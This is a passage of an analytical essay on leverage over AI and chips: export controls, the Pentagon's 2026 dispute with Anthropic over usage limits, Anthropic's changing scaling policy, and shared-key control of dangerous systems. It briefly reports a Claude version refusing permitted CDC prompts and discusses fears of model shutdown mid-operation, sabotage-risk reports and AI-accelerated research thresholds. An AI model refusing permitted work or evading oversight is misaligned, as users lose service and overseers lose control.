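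In July, the US government said it would allow H20 sales again. It had presented the restriction as a security measure, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent now described it as a negotiating chip, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to the agreement on magnets. Using the restriction as a bargaining tool made it less reliable as a brake, because a supply of magnets did not reduce any security risk the H20 had posed in April.

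The pattern repeated in the autumn. In September the United States extended its export restrictions to companies majority-owned by firms on its blacklists. On October 9, China announced that even some foreign-made goods would need a licence if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. After he met President Xi Jinping in South Korea on October 30, the two governments agreed to suspend these newest measures for a year.

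Both countries also worked on their alternatives. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, an American rare-earth company, and guaranteed it a minimum price. But the large magnet factory planned under the deal was not due to open until 2028, so China's threat would remain effective for years.

Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip even after the United States had agreed to allow its sale. The company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that the export controls speed up China's own chip industry. Supporters of the controls reply that China was pursuing self-sufficiency long before 2022 and that the controls slow it down by denying it equipment as well as chips. Both could be right, since restrictions can make China more determined to build its own chips while making them harder to build.

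Lutnick's stated aim was to sell China enough to keep its developers dependent on American technology. This resembles the steady fee in the example, where the holder keeps its position by not demanding too much. In December 2025 Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The Commerce Department moved these sales to case-by-case review in January 2026.

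### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon feared depending on a supplier that could refuse its requests, and Anthropic faced consequences for refusing. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). That autumn the Pentagon asked the company to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It said that Claude wasn't reliable enough for such warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI made possible.

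On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over his department, and gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all business with the company. Formal supply chain risk designations followed in March under two laws.

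Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote in a four-page memo setting out the Pentagon's reasoning that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation abroad. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Pentagon's position, argued that a company may decline the government's business but that the Pentagon must be able to rely on a critical supplier. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objected to the "operational uncertainty" created when such a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

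The evidence for sudden sabotage was weak. Judge Rita Lin of the California court found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once it was running on the Pentagon's systems. The limits on use existed only in the contract, and Anthropic couldn't see whether the Pentagon obeyed them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the operation. Michael said that Anthropic had once offered to consider exceptions to its restrictions if officials called for permission in real time, which would have given it a say at a critical moment. Lin found no evidence that it had sought any other part in operational decisions.

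The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, saw a longer-term danger. The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training and that the Pentagon can't keep using models that stay "trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the judges also took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly".

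A model could refuse a task without anyone at Anthropic intervening. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. But the Pentagon tests each version before using it. If a new version were too restrictive, the department could keep the old one while it looked for another supplier. The Pentagon's fear of gradual dependence is therefore more convincing than its fear of a sudden shutdown.

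The Pentagon found other suppliers quickly. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael said on September 10 that about 90% of classified work had moved to other companies' models. He called relying on a single model a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. By early October the department had stopped using Anthropic's tools (*El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, Prensa Libre, 2026, reprinted from the BBC), so Anthropic's supposed veto lasted about seven months.

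Anthropic stood to lose much more than the $200 million agreement, because many of its other customers sell to the military. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the company gave the D.C. Circuit evidence that it could lose hundreds of millions or billions of dollars in contracts. Anthropic could have survived losing the Pentagon as a customer, but Hegseth had used access to military contracts as a chokepoint against it.

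On August 27, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She pointed out that Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential to national security days before he called it a threat. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote that "we are very close here". Lin set aside one of the two designations and blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors.

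The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1 on September 25. The law behind it covers the risk that someone will manipulate a product to deny its function, and the majority held that the person's motive doesn't matter. It found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term rather than for its views. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was aimed at deception and sabotage, not at a supplier that openly enforces its terms. She warned that, on the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

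If Henderson is right about the effect, the ruling makes restraint riskier for every AI company that sells to the government. A supplier that used to risk one contract by refusing now also risks a finding that it endangers national security. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The case was still open in mid-November, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably rehear it, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

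### Limits on cutting people off

The law could impose a duty to serve on the holder, as it often does on electricity and telephone companies. In the numerical example, a rule that made the holder supply everyone for 15 a year would end its power to demand more. Such a duty suits a mostly harmless service with no practical substitute, but it suits a dangerous technology less well because the holder sometimes needs to refuse. Ukraine's defence ministry keeps a "white list" of verified Starlink terminals, while those used by Russian forces are blocked, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Внесені в «білий список» Starlink працюють, а термінали росіян*. A duty to connect every terminal would have put the Russian ones back online.

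Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act was also a threat to impose a duty to serve. Anthropic would have had to supply Claude for weapons it thought the model couldn't operate safely. Whether such a duty protects the user or removes a safeguard depends on whether the supplier is right about the danger, and the user is seldom a neutral judge of that.

A notice period leaves the holder free to refuse but gives the user time to prepare. With a year's notice, the customer in the example could raise the value of its alternative from 40 to 60 before losing access, so the holder could demand at most 40 a year afterwards. With three years' notice, the alternative would be as good as the original, although the customer would still have to pay to build it. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which would have had a similar effect.

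Requiring advance notice before a cutoff is dangerous in an emergency. A developer that discovers a customer using its model to attack hospitals should not have to wait even a day to stop it. The law could allow an immediate cutoff but require whoever controls the switch to say at once who ordered it, why, and when it will be reviewed, an explanation Ukraine did not get in October 2026.

Court review can make a holder produce its evidence. The government's case against Anthropic had relied on the claim that the company had a back door into its deployed models, but the government retreated from that claim once it had to defend it before Judge Lin. But courts are slow and tend to defer to governments on security. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation during an active military conflict, and by the time it ruled in September, most of the Pentagon's work had moved elsewhere.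 Lin had noted that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers, so review could protect Anthropic from punishment but could not keep the Pentagon as its customer. Review would be even less useful to a drone unit that needs its connection back the same morning.

Alternative suppliers reduce the switch holder's leverage without a regulator or a judge, but they also weaken justified refusals. Michael said that military users liked OpenAI's ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. Competition let the Pentagon escape an unjustified private veto if Anthropic was wrong about autonomous weapons, but if Anthropic was right, it let the Pentagon bypass a useful warning and Anthropic suffered for giving it. A limit on the weapons themselves, binding on every supplier, would avoid both problems because no company could win the contract by dropping the limit.

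## Companies that bind themselves

The Pentagon dropped Anthropic because the company would not give up two limits on how customers could use Claude. Frontier developers have also set limits on themselves by promising not to train or release certain models until they have protections in place. Such a promise could bind a company, as the bet bound Schelling's house buyer, if the penalty for breaking it were large enough.

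Most of these policies rely on if-then commitments. A developer names a dangerous capability and the safeguards it would require, and promises to pause if a model reaches that capability before the safeguards are ready. For example, a developer might promise that once a model can help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, the developer will reliably block such requests and protect the model's weights from theft. Until it could do both, it would not release the model or train a stronger one.

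A developer who thinks this danger is decades away can make the same promise as one who expects it next year, since neither has to stop anything yet. But they won't have to act on the promise until the model has become very valuable.

### Anthropic's pause pledge, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a blog post by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic's policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels largely blank, because the models that would need them were still several generations away. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment" not to train or deploy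 models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

The pledge always had an escape clause. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. Williams and Freund explain that the second version, from October 2024, made the clause much broader. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the pledge's thresholds without equivalent protections. If it did so, it would put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. The new clause could therefore apply in any race against a less careful rival.

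Anthropic reviewed its own compliance after the first year and listed four shortfalls, including finishing one round of tests three days late and leaving out some standard techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that none of the shortfalls had made its models appreciably less safe, and it lengthened the testing interval from three months to six.

Anthropic faced a harder test in May 2025, when it activated its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons although it was uncertain whether its models had crossed the threshold. But that same month it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the attackers it covered, and version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past the filters, not from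 an employee stealing the weights. That may be right, but the company was deciding how strict the standard should be just as it had to meet it.

### Why Anthropic dropped the pledge

On February 24, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the pause pledge with two lists. The first covers what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals' actions, such as keeping its ASL-3 protections. The second makes more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, including security strong enough to stop most state-backed thieves. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the second list unilaterally.

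Anthropic also promised two new kinds of document. In a Frontier Safety Roadmap, it sets public safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". In Risk Reports, due every three to six months, it assesses the danger from its models, including some that it uses only internally, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risk. If that explanation relies heavily on the argument that rivals would create the danger anyway, the company's board and its independent trust must approve the report.

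Anthropic's main reason for the change was that a developer who pauses alone may make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. Suppose a careful developer's system has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, a careless rival's has a 6% chance, and each is equally likely to finish first. The overall risk is 4%, but it rises to 6% if the careful developer drops out.

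The argument depends on how the rival reacts. If the rival is careless only because someone is chasing it, and would cut its risk to 3% with more time, the careful developer lowers the overall risk from 4% to 3% by dropping out. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) makes this kind of objection in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, where he says he thinks Anthropic's attempt to lead on safety from the front of the field also pushes other companies to race towards superintelligence. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, partly agrees. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a leading company can pull others upwards with more force but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

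Anthropic's other reason was that the old policy gave it an incentive to conclude that a model fell just short of a high threshold, because declaring that the model had crossed it would have meant very expensive safeguards or a pause. Ambiguous tests made it easier to conclude that the model fell short. Anthropic (2026) gives the example of biology, where the company's models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either, and laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the results came in.

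The pressure was already visible on February 10, two weeks before the change, when Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. The company admitted that it was getting harder to rule out such a crossing and that its assessment was more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, so the incentive did not stop it from disclosing the problem.

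Under any self-imposed policy, a larger penalty for breaking a promise gives a company more reason to keep it, but also more reason to deny that it applies. If Anthropic thinks there is a 60% chance that a model has crossed the threshold for a costly pause, it can avoid the pause by emphasising the 40% chance that the model hasn't. The incentive to deny would disappear only if someone outside the company judged whether the threshold had been crossed.

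### Was dropping it the honest choice?

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but became more positive as they studied it. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have paused when its safeguards fell short, and lost ground by doing so. It could have kept the pledge and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to play down the danger it was adding. The third option, which Anthropic chose and they prefer, was to drop the pledge openly and publish more about the risks. They also value the reporting on internal models, since a model can be dangerous before its release.

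Their main worry is that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model that poses unacceptable risks. Deploying a model in breach of a pledge to pause would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators, and pausing would have been a credible warning. A report that admits to high risk and then justifies going ahead would cause much less alarm. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the extra transparency. Anthropic still sets its own goals and mostly grades its own progress, and they think it could have promised more, such as a minimum level of safety spending.

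Many people had thought the pledge was binding, and some of them say Anthropic broke their trust. Williams and Freund agree that the company gave this impression and failed to correct it. They were less troubled than others by the loss of the pledge, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. Honesty is a good defence of the 2026 change, but it does not excuse the more than two years in which the company benefited from a promise that outsiders thought was firmer than it was.

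### When Anthropic still promises to delay

Anthropic replaced the old escape clause with an appendix on competitors. The table sets out the appendix's three scenarios from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8 and was still current on December 2.

| What has to be true | What Anthropic promises | Does it promise to delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has a "highly capable" model or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as needed, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
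| It has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction for its own highly capable models | Yes, as needed, until it matches them |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

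These scenarios do not cover a close race against a rival with weak safeguards, where Anthropic has no duty to delay. One such rival releases it from the second promise, even if every other competitor is careful. The first promise lasts only as long as the lead, so if its rivals kept going, a company four months ahead would have to delay for about four months, whether or not it had made its system safe by then.

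Under the 2024 policy, a company unsure about its rivals' safeguards had to keep its own at the required level, but under the new one it can stay at the lower level until it has strong evidence that its rivals have done better. If every developer adopted the second promise and waited for such evidence, all of them could keep the promise without any of them ever being the first to strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies. Since version 3.1, issued in April, the appendix has also stated that the company may pause in other situations, but it was already free to do so and is not obliged to.

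A model counts as "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI capabilities are improving at least twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI. The second test also requires that the pace be more than twice the fastest sustained rate Anthropic saw before AI contributed much, that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the faster pace, and that the trend look likely to speed up further.

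Doubling the rate means making two years of ordinary progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold in one year and 81-fold in two. A company would have to make that 81-fold gain in a single year to meet this part of the test.

### The threshold that Anthropic says it has met

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic wrote in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met the threshold. On November 2, it had written only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, according to a comparison of the filing's versions in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). Anthropic based the new conclusion on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, as the policy allows. On November 9, it had published a safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2, saying that this model probably did not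 meet the threshold.

It is therefore unclear whether the first scenario applies. That depends on how soon the expected models will arrive, which the filing leaves out, and on whether there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications".

It may have crossed the threshold months earlier. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access to a private version of the company's August Risk Report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated that the private report's figures implied progress 1.97 times as fast as the baseline, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward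 thinking that the threshold had not been crossed in July.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing personally and had not seen the private material, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the company had crossed the policy's threshold. Cotra relied on METR's wider investigation, which Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarized as showing development around twice as fast as a year earlier. The policy instead measures progress against a baseline without significant help from AI.

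Anthropic had also changed the threshold on July 8, a week before the date the August report covered. The change made clear that a steady or slowing pace of progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. The company said it wanted to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady trend might simply continue. Others may find that reasonable, but nobody outside the company had to agree to the change before it took effect.

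The November declaration gives some support to Anthropic's argument about incentives, because it came after the company had removed the automatic pause. But the threat of legal liability may have done more than the safety policy to prompt it. A company that sells shares can be sued over a misleading prospectus, and Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

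### The clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have competitor clauses. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 let the company relax its safeguards if it had rigorously confirmed that another developer had released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to publicly acknowledge the change, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

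Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 was looser. The company wrote that some safeguards have much less value to society unless every relevant developer uses them, and that its own adoption might depend on whether others followed similar protocols. It did not promise to announce a decision to hold back, or to remain more careful than the least careful developer.

OpenAI's clause has the clearest limit, because it requires the company to stay more protective than a careless rival. But that limit depends on how weak the rival's safeguards are. If OpenAI's safeguards rate 80 on some scale and a new competitor's rate 40, OpenAI could drop to 41, provided it judged that the overall risk had barely changed. Anthropic would keep its existing ASL-3 protections however careless a rival was, but those may be too weak for a much more capable model.

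### How well companies have kept their promises

The best evidence on compliance across the industry concerns an earlier set of promises, which companies made to the White House from 2023 onwards. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Wang, Huang and colleagues, scores 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. On securing model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

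These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct, so a company with excellent security would score zero if it disclosed nothing about it. The low scores still matter, even if some of the companies did better in private, because outsiders cannot rely on a promise they cannot check.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) rated 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Almost none of the companies specified the capabilities at which they would pause development, and a company can comply fully with a framework that omits this without ever having to pause.

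Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how a company can dispute that it broke its own promise. In 2023, Google promised to publish safety reports for significant new models. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a short first report about three weeks later. When critics complained, the company replied that the early release had been experimental. Because Google had written the promise itself, it could decide what counted as a release.

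In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* gave Anthropic the highest overall grade among seven companies, but that grade was only a C+. No company got more than a D for its plans to prevent existential risks.

### Which promises have held

On November 18, 2026, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and that its organisers also cited the end of the pause pledge. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster development, and included Judea Pearl and Steven Pinker. The organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures by November 24,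 according to the Center's newsletter *AISN #86*.

Anthropic can't answer the statement by pointing to a better record than its competitors', because the statement's standard is absolute. Amodei responded to some of these concerns in his November 30 essay. He defended the company's strategy, rejected a complete halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, and said the field needed to slow down. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. It was also moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work.

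Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, instead describes the step as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. The distinction matters because a company can still use an unreleased model to speed up its own research.

This delay is the best evidence so far that a frontier developer will slow down voluntarily while rivals continue. But Amodei called it proactive, and no promise in the appendix clearly required it, so it shows more about what the company was willing to do in November than about what its policy can compel it to do. The delay may also have cost the company little. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, although weekend rumours of a code-breaking breakthrough at the company may have affected the price.

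Amodei's proposal on self-improvement gives a rough measure of what Anthropic will do alone. He wants every developer to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to build the next one. Anthropic will itself try out a wait of 14 days, roughly a sixth to a quarter as long.

Anthropic has best kept the promises that let it keep building. It has maintained its ASL-3 protections since May 2025, apart from the security standard, which it narrowed that month. It published Risk Reports in February and August. It also met a Roadmap goal almost three months early. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system for finding jailbreaks, whose findings the company was to compare with the combined findings of outside participants in its bug bounties. Anthropic assessed the result itself, and the goal covered only filters against chemical and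 biological weapons.

Publication has held up less well for the most sensitive information. Anthropic had promised to show its complete Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance, but since July it has only had to show them to at least 200 employees. It gave METR extensive access, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. The company wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. That is a serious reason, but the redactions mean the public has to rely on METR's conclusions without being able to check them.

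The promises that Anthropic weakened or dropped were the ones that could have stopped development. It widened the escape clause in 2024, dropped the pause pledge in 2026 and changed the research threshold several times. It made these changes openly, each time giving reasons that many careful people accept. But Anthropic can change its policy with the approval of its own board, after consulting its trust, whereas Schelling's buyer could not cancel his bet whenever the house became more attractive.

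## Dividing control among several hands

A company can weaken its own safety policy because the people who made the policy also control the switch. One remedy is to share control of the switch with other people, so that no one acting alone can start a dangerous system or keep it running. How well this works depends on how many people must agree and whether they judge independently.

### How many keys it should take

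Suppose five people each hold a key, and a company wants to launch a system that is too dangerous to launch. Each key-holder has a 10% chance of wrongly favouring the launch. If one key is enough, the system stays off only when all five judge correctly. The chance of that is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the system launches 41% of the time. If three must agree, it launches about 0.9% of the time, and if all five must agree, 0.001%.

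Unanimity is a bad rule for stopping a system. Suppose five people hold keys to a system that is already running, and each independently has a 60% chance of recognising a danger. If any one key can stop the system, the chance of a stop is 99%, because it fails only when all five miss the danger. The chance falls to 68% if three must agree and 8% if all five must. Trains use the one-key rule for emergency stops, letting any passenger pull the brake even though only the driver can set the train moving.

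Rules that make it easier to stop a system cause more needless shutdowns. If each key-holder also has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe system dangerous, a one-key rule shuts down a safe system 41% of the time. Suppose 5% of running systems are dangerous and failing to stop one does 100 units of harm. If a needless shutdown does 1 unit, the one-key rule is best, with an expected harm of 0.44, against 0.51 for two keys and 1.6 for three. If a needless shutdown does 10 units, as it might when hospitals rely on the system, two keys are best, at 1.2, against 3.9 for one key and 1.7 for three. A company could reduce the harm from needless shutdowns by letting any key-holder stop the system for a day and requiring three to keep it off for longer.

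Strict rules for starting a system also block good ones. If each of five key-holders has an 80% chance of recognising a safe and useful system, all five approve it only 33% of the time, but at least three approve it 94% of the time.

All these figures assume that the five people judge independently. Suppose instead that half the time they all rely on the same test report and reach the same verdict, right or wrong. The table compares this case with full independence and with five people who always agree.

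| Keys needed | Bad launch: independent | Bad launch: half shared | Bad launch: always shared | Needed stop: independent | Needed stop: half shared | Needed stop: always shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 41% | 25% | 10% | 99% | 79% | 60% |
| Three | 0.9% | 5.4% | 10% | 68% | 64% | 60% |
| All five | 0.001% | 5% | 10% | 8% | 34% | 60% |

Requiring five people to approve a launch is no safer than requiring one if the five always agree. The best figure in the table assumes that they judge independently. If they instead make a single shared judgment just 1% of the time, a unanimous bad launch becomes about 100 times as likely. A sixth key-holder from the same company who reads the same report therefore adds very little protection, while one with a separate source of information may add a lot.

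A key-holder can also use a veto to bargain. If a launch needs unanimous consent and is worth 100 to the other key-holders, one key-holder can withhold consent until promised a share of that 100, whatever they think about safety.

### The unilateralist's curse

Under the one-key rule, a bad launch can happen even when everyone is well-meaning and careful. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several well-meaning agents who can each take an action that affects everyone. The one who acts is likely to be the one who most overestimates the benefits, just as the winner of an auction has often overpaid.

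If each of N agents has a probability p of mistaking a harmful action for a good one, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. In the paper's main example, each agent sees the action's true value plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, a single agent wrongly judges it to be positive 16% of the time, but with four agents the chance that at least one acts is about 50%.

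Many people in nineteenth-century Australia could have introduced wild rabbits. In 1859 one grazier, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two for hunting, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Similarly, when several AI developers have models of about the same strength, any of them can publish its model's weights, and nobody can take them back, so the developer least worried about the risks decides for everyone.

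The curse also works in reverse when any one agent can block an action. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution that the other four think would do good. Replacing a one-key rule with unanimity therefore leads to too few actions instead of too many.

They suggest three cures. The agents can share their evidence before anyone acts, but this doesn't help when the evidence is itself dangerous, such as the recipe for a weapon. Each agent can also be more cautious. Before acting alone, an agent should estimate the action's value given that everyone else has declined to take it. If good and bad actions are equally common in the example, two agents should each act only when their estimate is above 0.54, and four only when it is above 1. With four agents, this cuts the chance of taking an action worth −1 from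 about 50% to 9%, while the chance of taking one worth +1 falls only from almost 100% to 94%.

The last remedy is for agents to defer to the group when they act, even if they still disagree with it. They could follow existing law or hold a vote. Even letting the tallest agent decide would remove the bias, though it would expose everyone to that agent's mistakes. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work.

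A vote requires choosing who should take part. If only those able to act can vote, the vote excludes people who never acquired the means because they thought the action was a bad idea. A vote among frontier developers, for example, would leave out everyone who had declined to become one.

Critics think the argument discourages people who are right to act alone. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers in 1971, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum essay, observes that people often mention the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes like Ellsberg's may be easier to remember than failures. They also accept that more conformity could make matters worse where institutions already suppress dissent. Another forum essay, *Rational Unilateralists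 Aren't So Cursed*, stresses that the curse affects only agents who take their own estimates at face value.

### Who can launch a nuclear weapon

The US military divides the power to carry out a nuclear launch, but not the power to order one. Its two-person rule forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon or its launch controls, and each person in the pair must know enough to spot a wrong move by the other. In the underground centres that control Minuteman missiles, two officers must turn their keys together, and the keys are too far apart for one person to reach both.

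One crew cannot normally launch the missiles alone either. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, explained in 2017 that five crews share control of a squadron of 50 missiles and that two crews are enough to launch them. This rule guards against a rogue crew without giving the crews a veto over the president. If each crew had a 20% chance of refusing an order, at least four would have to refuse to stop the launch, which would happen 0.7% of the time.

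Coded locks called permissive action links prevent the people holding a nuclear weapon from arming it without a code from higher command. Some versions disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. President Kennedy ordered the locks in 1962 for American weapons in Europe, some of which sat on allied aircraft and missiles with few American guards.

Commanders worried that a lock might stop a weapon from working in a war. Blair said that Strategic Air Command dealt with this by setting the Minuteman launch code to eight zeros and leaving it there until 1977, which the Air Force has denied. If Blair was right, the people the lock was supposed to restrain had made it useless, and outsiders did not know for years.

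No one else has to agree to the president's order. Officers check that it really comes from the president, and they may refuse an illegal order, as General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2017 that he would. But an officer with a few minutes and little information would struggle to judge whether the order is legal. Defenders of sole authority usually argue that the president must be able to act quickly because enemy missiles could arrive in half an hour or less, and that if a second person's consent were required, an enemy could prevent retaliation by killing that person.

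That defence doesn't apply to an American first strike, which has no such deadline. In 2016, Senator Ed Markey and Ted Lieu, who later co-sponsored the AI kill switch bill, proposed a bill that would require a president to get a declaration of war from Congress before using nuclear weapons first. Congress has not passed it.

The need for one more officer's consent may have prevented a nuclear attack in October 1962. American destroyers were dropping small charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface, and by some accounts its captain wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, talked him out of it. Accounts differ on how close the captain came to firing and on whose consent he needed.

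No country has suffered an unauthorised nuclear detonation. This is weak evidence that any particular rule works, because few people may ever have attempted one.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's board could remove the chief executive without asking investors. The company began as a nonprofit, and after 2019 the nonprofit's directors controlled a subsidiary that raised money from investors, including Microsoft. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, call such directors "self-appointed mission guardians" because they choose their own successors and can sacrifice profit for the company's mission.

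On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They apparently acted partly out of concern about safety. The directors had the authority to stop a launch, but they had learned of ChatGPT's release only after it happened, so they lacked the information they needed to use that authority.

Microsoft, which got a few minutes' notice of the firing, offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed. About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft unless Altman returned and the board resigned. Altman got his job back within five days, and only one of the directors who had fired him, Adam D'Angelo, stayed on the board.

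Employees had a veto in practice, though not in the company's legal documents, because the company was worth little without them and many of them owned a stake in its profits. A board that wants to stop a system therefore needs either enough support among the people who run it or a way to keep it stopped if they object.

Fried and Reiter instead draw the lesson that such guardians may do too much. The firing may have made OpenAI less safe, because several researchers thought to be especially concerned with safety later left to start competing companies. Fried and Reiter compare the firing with a dispute at Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, whose independent directors announced in 2021 that they would end sales by its Israeli licensee. Unilever, the parent company, responded by giving the licensee the permanent right to sell the ice cream in Israel.

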